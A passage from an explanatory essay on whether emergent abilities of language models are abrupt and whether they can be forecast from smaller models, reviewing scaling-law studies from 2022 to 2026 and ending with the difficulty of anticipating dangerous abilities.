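|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 46.7% | 54.0% | 54.9% |
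| 8 billion | 20.0% | 14.0% | 56.5% |
| 62 billion | 44.8% | 61.3% | 90.8% |
| 540 billion | 88.3% | 86.7% | 97.1% |

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows a similar reversal, in which performance fell as models got larger but rose again with GPT-4. OpenAI gives this as an example of a capability that remains hard to predict.

Wei, Kim and colleagues speculate that the task contains an easier "distractor task". In their explanation, the smallest models can't do either task, medium-sized ones learn to judge the bet by its outcome, which gives the wrong answer, and the largest ones work out the odds.

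This could produce a U-shaped curve without any sudden change. Suppose the four models judge by the outcome on 7%, 60%, 45% and 8% of questions, work out the odds on 0%, 0%, 35% and 85%, and guess on the rest. Their scores would be 46.5%, 20%, 45% and 88.5%, almost exactly the results with the original prompt. Yet the recovery couldn't be predicted from the scores of the two smallest models. So hindsight neglect is better evidence that abilities can be unpredictable than that models change abruptly. Even the unpredictability is limited, because scores had already started to rise with the 62-billion-parameter PaLM.

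Wei is probably right that changing the metric wouldn't remove the U-shape. The contest scored this task by a continuous loss, so accuracy alone doesn't seem to have created the decline. But the U-shape does disappear when the prompt is changed so that the reasoning is written out. Scores then rise at every step, even though the researchers graded those answers by exact match.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* offers another possible cause of U-shaped curves. Average accuracy on the counting task fell and then rose as the networks grew wider. Accuracy among the successful runs rose throughout, and only the chance of a run succeeding dipped. Nobody has shown that this happened with PaLM or GPT-4.

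### Chain-of-thought prompting

Wei's other closing example is chain-of-thought prompting, the technique behind the table's last column. It gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, usually by showing it a worked example. Wei says small models do worse with it than when they answer directly, while large models do much better. He thinks small models can't sustain a long chain of reasoning and "end up confusing themselves". In the 2022 paper, the technique began to help on math word problems at about 10^23 FLOPs, or roughly 100 billion parameters.

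If a small model solves fewer problems with the technique and a larger model solves more, the technique's effect has reversed, and partial credit for the final answer wouldn't easily explain that away. But the reversal needn't be abrupt. The curves for performance with and without the technique can both be smooth and still cross at the model size where the technique starts to help.

That point has since moved to much smaller models. In 2022, Wei, Kim and colleagues found that PaLM models with 8 billion parameters or more benefited on almost all of their tasks. In its 2025 paper on the reasoning model R1, DeepSeek reported that a model with only 1.5 billion parameters solved 83.9% of MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. DeepSeek had trained this model on reasoning generated by the far larger R1.

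The threshold of 100 billion parameters was therefore specific to the models and training methods of 2022, and small models can reason step by step with the right training. Wei and colleagues had written that once researchers discover an ability in a large model, they may find ways to give it to smaller ones, as had already happened with following instructions. DeepSeek's small model is an example, since it learned from a large model that could already reason.

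## Can a jump be forecast from smaller models?

Wei wrote that a smooth surrogate metric, such as cross-entropy loss, would be "very significant" if it let people predict a jump in a more important score. To do this, a developer would measure the loss and accuracy of several small models, predict the loss of a large one, and use that to estimate its exact-match accuracy. In May 2023, Wei hadn't seen "any substantial evidence" that this worked. He and his co-authors had found in their 2022 paper that loss improved while the ordinary scores stayed flat, but this hadn't helped them predict when the scores would rise.

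### OpenAI's coding forecast

Two months earlier, OpenAI had published a similar forecast in its GPT-4 report. The forecast used HumanEval, a set of programming problems on which a model's code either passes or fails. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's results from models trained with at most a thousandth as much computation, and registered the predictions before GPT-4's training finished.

The smooth measure was the logarithm of the pass rate, averaged over a set of problems P. With C for training computation and positive constants α and k, the formula was

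−average over P of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

Suppose one small model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and another solves it once in 100. Both would look like failures on a graph of single-attempt accuracy, but their negative log pass rates are 6.9 and 4.6, so the improvement is easy to see.

OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the only one in the published graph. OpenAI writes that its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

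This was substantial evidence that an all-or-nothing score can be predictable, and Wei's post understates it. He says that GPT-4's loss was predicted using a thousandth of the computation, but OpenAI's report gives that figure for the coding forecast.

The forecast didn't cover the hardest case, though, which is problems that the small models never solved. OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once, because it couldn't measure lower pass rates. It also forecast the average log pass rate, which isn't the score most people want. If a model passes one problem 90% of the time and another 10%, its average pass rate is 50%, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 30%.

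### From log-likelihood to accuracy

Multiple-choice tests are harder to forecast because accuracy also depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong answers. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined each step of the calculation from log-likelihood to accuracy. The team included all three researchers who wrote the mirage paper. They tested five model families on twelve benchmarks and measured, for each question, how closely the score followed training computation. A correlation of 1 means that more computation always gave a higher score, and 0 means no consistent relationship.

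They began with the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct option out of everything it could write. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90% of them had a correlation above 0.75. Converting the logarithm into a probability doesn't change the order of the models, so the rank correlations stayed the same.

The next step restricts the model to the listed options:

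share of correct option = p(correct) / sum of p over all listed options

After this step, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75. The last step, which gives the model a point if the correct option has the largest share, weakened the correlations further.

Suppose a question has two options. A small model gives the correct one a probability of 0.001 and the wrong one 0.0005, so the correct option has two-thirds of their combined probability and the model gets the question right. A larger model gives them 0.01 and 0.02. The correct option is now ten times as probable, but its share has fallen to one-third, so the model gets the question wrong. The researchers found that larger models tend to put more probability on both correct and incorrect options. For any given probability on the correct option, the probability on the incorrect ones can vary by many orders of magnitude.

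Switching to Brier scores did almost nothing to restore the lost correlation. In the researchers' example, a model gives the correct answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4. If it puts 0.2 on each of the other options, it gets the question right, and its Brier score, summed over the options, is 0.48. If it puts the remaining 0.6 on a single wrong option, it gets the question wrong, and its Brier score is 0.72. Forecasting accuracy or the Brier score therefore requires knowing how the model spreads probability over the wrong options.

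This corrects the 2023 paper, in which LaMDA's jumps disappeared under the Brier score. A score can rise smoothly and still be hard to predict. Schaeffer and his co-authors suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question, but leave open whether anyone can do this accurately.

### Forecasts of whole benchmarks

A benchmark's total score may still be predictable when single questions aren't. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) provided the earliest strong evidence of this for abilities on Wei's own list, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They collected 77 published models from 21 families instead of training new ones. They found that three numbers per model could summarize about 97% of the variation in scores on standard benchmarks. Within each family, the main number rose linearly with the logarithm of training computation,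 though some families gained more ability than others from the same computation.

The researchers then fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score on a new task from those three numbers. They fitted it to weaker models and tested it on stronger ones. It accurately predicted scores on four BIG-Bench tasks that the 2022 paper had called emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. It also predicted how much chain-of-thought prompting, one of Wei's two closing examples, would help stronger models with math problems.

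Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and the predictions held up well. With dozens of models instead of a handful, the apparent jumps became steep but smooth curves. However, the method predicts one score from other scores, so a developer who hasn't trained a model yet must first forecast its results on the standard benchmarks. Also, some of the weaker models already scored slightly above chance on the new task.

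Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) were more pessimistic in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores fell with scale, changed direction, were noisy, showed no trend or rose suddenly. Details of the setup also mattered. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, followed a clean trend in one study but moved up and down in another, which used fewer answer choices.

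The 39% figure applies only to one kind of formula, in which the score follows a straight line after a suitable transformation of the loss. An S-shaped curve counts as a failure because it is hard to extrapolate. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to "current practice" and say that better techniques may overcome the problem. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that choosing the metric carefully removes only some of the irregularity.

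A group at Apple got better results with a different formula. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and related accuracy Q directly to training computation C, with positive constants A and α:

−log(Q) = A / C^α

For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing scored zero. The table shows what this formula gives if every tenfold increase in computation halves the negative logarithm.

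| Training computation | −log(Q) | Accuracy Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 4.61 | 1% |
| 100 | 2.30 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1.15 | 32% |
| 10,000 | 0.58 | 56% |

Accuracy looks flat and then climbs steeply, even though one formula describes the whole range. The p^L model behind the mirage argument predicts the same shape.

The Apple researchers fitted the formula to models trained with up to 6×10^21 FLOPs and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much. The average error over twelve benchmarks was about 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on the GSM8K math problems. They also tried the two-step method Wei had described, which predicts a form of loss from computation and then accuracy from that loss. Its average error was 4.4 or 4.7 points, depending on the formula, compared with 1.5 for the direct method on the same test. They attribute the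 difference to errors in the first step growing in the second.

But these forecasts don't cover the flat part of the curve. Krajewski and colleagues fitted only results at least five points above chance, which would exclude the first two rows of the table. They also say that prediction is reliable only above a certain amount of computation, which varies by task. The trends depend on the training data too. Models trained only on C4, a collection of web text, did no better than chance on code and math.

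Schaeffer, who co-wrote the mirage paper, later tried forecasting too. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) used smaller models from the public Pythia family to predict the largest one's results on GSM8K. Predictions based on computation were reliable only if the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the target's computation. Predictions based on the probability that a model gives to a correct worked solution were no more accurate overall, but the fitted formula stayed stable even when the fit included only models that used about 100,000 times less computation than the target.

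Worked solutions help because a model that can't solve a problem may still predict some of the right steps. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, measured how well models predicted each token of an expert's solution, for instance by how highly they ranked it. Forecasts of accuracy based on these measures had roughly half the error of existing methods across an 18-fold increase in training computation.

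### Hinted scaling laws

The best forecast from the flat part of the curve appeared in November 2026 in *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026). The researchers made a test easier until small models could pass some of it, then worked back to a forecast for the original test. Two of them, Percy Liang and Tatsunori Hashimoto, also co-wrote the 2022 paper, and Wei thanks both in his post for helpful discussions.

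The researchers used three kinds of hint, each with an adjustable strength H, where zero means no help:

- Truncation shows the model the beginning of a worked solution. At H = 0.3 it sees the first 30%.
- Masking shows the whole solution with some words hidden. At H = 0.3 it sees a random 30% of the words.
- Logit mixing lets a stronger "teacher" model help choose each token. The researchers add the two models' scores for every possible next token, after multiplying the teacher's scores by H.

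They removed the final answers from the solutions shown to the models, so that a model couldn't simply copy them.

Much of the testing used Delphi, a family of models trained with the same recipe on between 3×10^18 and 10^23 FLOPs. On GSM8K without hints, every Delphi model below 10^22 FLOPs answered between 0.5% and 2% of the questions correctly. When shown half the words of the solution, every model from 9×10^18 FLOPs upward scored above 7%. Accuracy rose smoothly as hints got stronger, and a stronger hint had much the same effect as a larger model.

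One formula describes both effects:

accuracy(C, H) = max(F, B + (A − B) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

Here C is the base-10 logarithm of training computation, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A and B are the upper and lower limits of the S-curve, and F is a floor for models that almost always fail. The sum inside the brackets determines how much help has the same effect as a given increase in scale. If β₁ is 1 and β₂ is 2, raising H by 0.5 has the same effect as a tenfold increase in computation. The researchers fit the formula to small models at every hint strength, then set H to zero to predict a larger model's accuracy without help.

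A forecast made with logit mixing, using only models trained with up to 10^20 FLOPs, came within 3 percentage points of the 10^23-FLOP model's actual GSM8K accuracy of 25.9%. An ordinary S-curve fitted to the same models' unhinted scores was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when the fit included models of up to 10^22 FLOPs. The ability was emergent by the 2022 definition, and the hinted forecast predicted it from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation.

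The researchers also tested truncation and masking on released model families, using competition math and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. Across these families and Delphi, the median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for ordinary scaling laws. In one case, an ordinary curve fitted to two small Qwen2.5 models predicted that a larger one would score almost 100%. It scored 12%, and the hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

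An appendix tests Wei's proposed route on Delphi. The researchers predicted the models' loss on worked GSM8K solutions from computation, then converted the loss into accuracy. Using small models alone, they got a nearly flat line at zero and missed the largest model's score by 16 to 24 points. Nearly all the accuracies they could use to fit the conversion were close to zero, so they couldn't tell at what loss accuracy would start to rise. Overall loss was not the obstacle, since a forecast registered in advance came within 0.2% of the largest model's final loss using 300 times less computation, according to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*.

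Adding results from eleven stronger outside models fixed the conversion from loss to accuracy, but small errors in the predicted loss still produced large errors in accuracy. A developer building the strongest model in the world also wouldn't have stronger models to draw on. On this test, at least, the loss and accuracy of small models weren't enough to forecast the jump, and the successful forecast also needed the small models' accuracy with help.

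A hint is useful for forecasting only if it helps the better small models more. As a control, the researchers gave models the correct answer with probability H. Every model that scored zero without help then scored exactly H, so the results couldn't show which of them was closest to solving the problems.

The method has several limits:

- It needs a correct worked solution to every problem. The best Delphi forecast also needed a stronger teacher, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For an ability that no model has yet, human experts would have to write the solutions.
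- The main test left out model families in which every member scored zero without hints, on the grounds that predicting zero is trivial. This means the headline error doesn't measure how often the method would raise a false alarm about an ability that never appears. The researchers also excluded cases in which every model scored above zero.
- Luck in training matters, as in the experiments with random seeds described earlier. With one training run at each size, the average error of the Delphi forecasts was 10.2 points, against 3.3 with several runs at most sizes.
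- The 10^23-FLOP model already existed when the researchers tested their method, whereas OpenAI registered its coding forecast in advance.

### Forecasting dangerous abilities

Wei ends his post by welcoming work on prediction, because what emerges "includes risks as well as abilities". Van Adrichem and colleagues hope that hinting will help safety teams anticipate dangerous abilities, but they haven't tried it on safety tests.

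Every method above starts with a particular test that someone has to choose, so a forecast about writing code does not predict an ability that nobody thought to measure. Wei makes a similar point at the start of his post when he says that the full range of emerged abilities is unknown because nobody has tested every possible task.

Even for a known danger, good test data may be hard to get. A worked solution to a task about building a biological weapon would itself be dangerous. Hacking may be easier to test, since researchers could replay part of a successful attack in a closed test network and let the model finish it. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest such hints for tasks with many steps. They also estimate that one attempt at a cyberattack exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute costs $3,000 to $5,000 with the strongest models. At that price, seeing one success from a model that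 succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would cost about $3 million to $5 million. Measuring very low success rates by repetition is therefore rarely practical.

A forecast error of three points makes little difference when a model solves 26% of math problems. Near zero, the same error can be the difference between a model that never succeeds and one that succeeds 3% of the time, which is enough to be dangerous if an attacker can try repeatedly.

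Broad trends don't solve this forecasting problem. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, summarizes progress on its largely software tasks as a "time horizon". As Fox explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, researchers time human experts on many tasks, then estimate how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer for people. The horizon is the task length at which that chance reaches a chosen level, usually 50%. Horizons on METR's chart have grown exponentially. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less, so METR has to build new ones as models improve.

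That trend is useful for planning, but it doesn't predict when any single ability will appear. A model with an eight-hour horizon might succeed at one eight-hour task 95% of the time and at another 5% of the time. If the second task were a cyberattack, its success rate could jump the following month without changing the average much. Wei's argument about total loss applies here too.

The rate of improvement can also change. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that several broad measures began to improve faster around the release of reasoning models in 2024, so a forecast fitted to earlier data would have been too low. Epoch AI adds that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to check. A forecast date based on progress in software could therefore be too early for laboratory work, where checking a result may take weeks.
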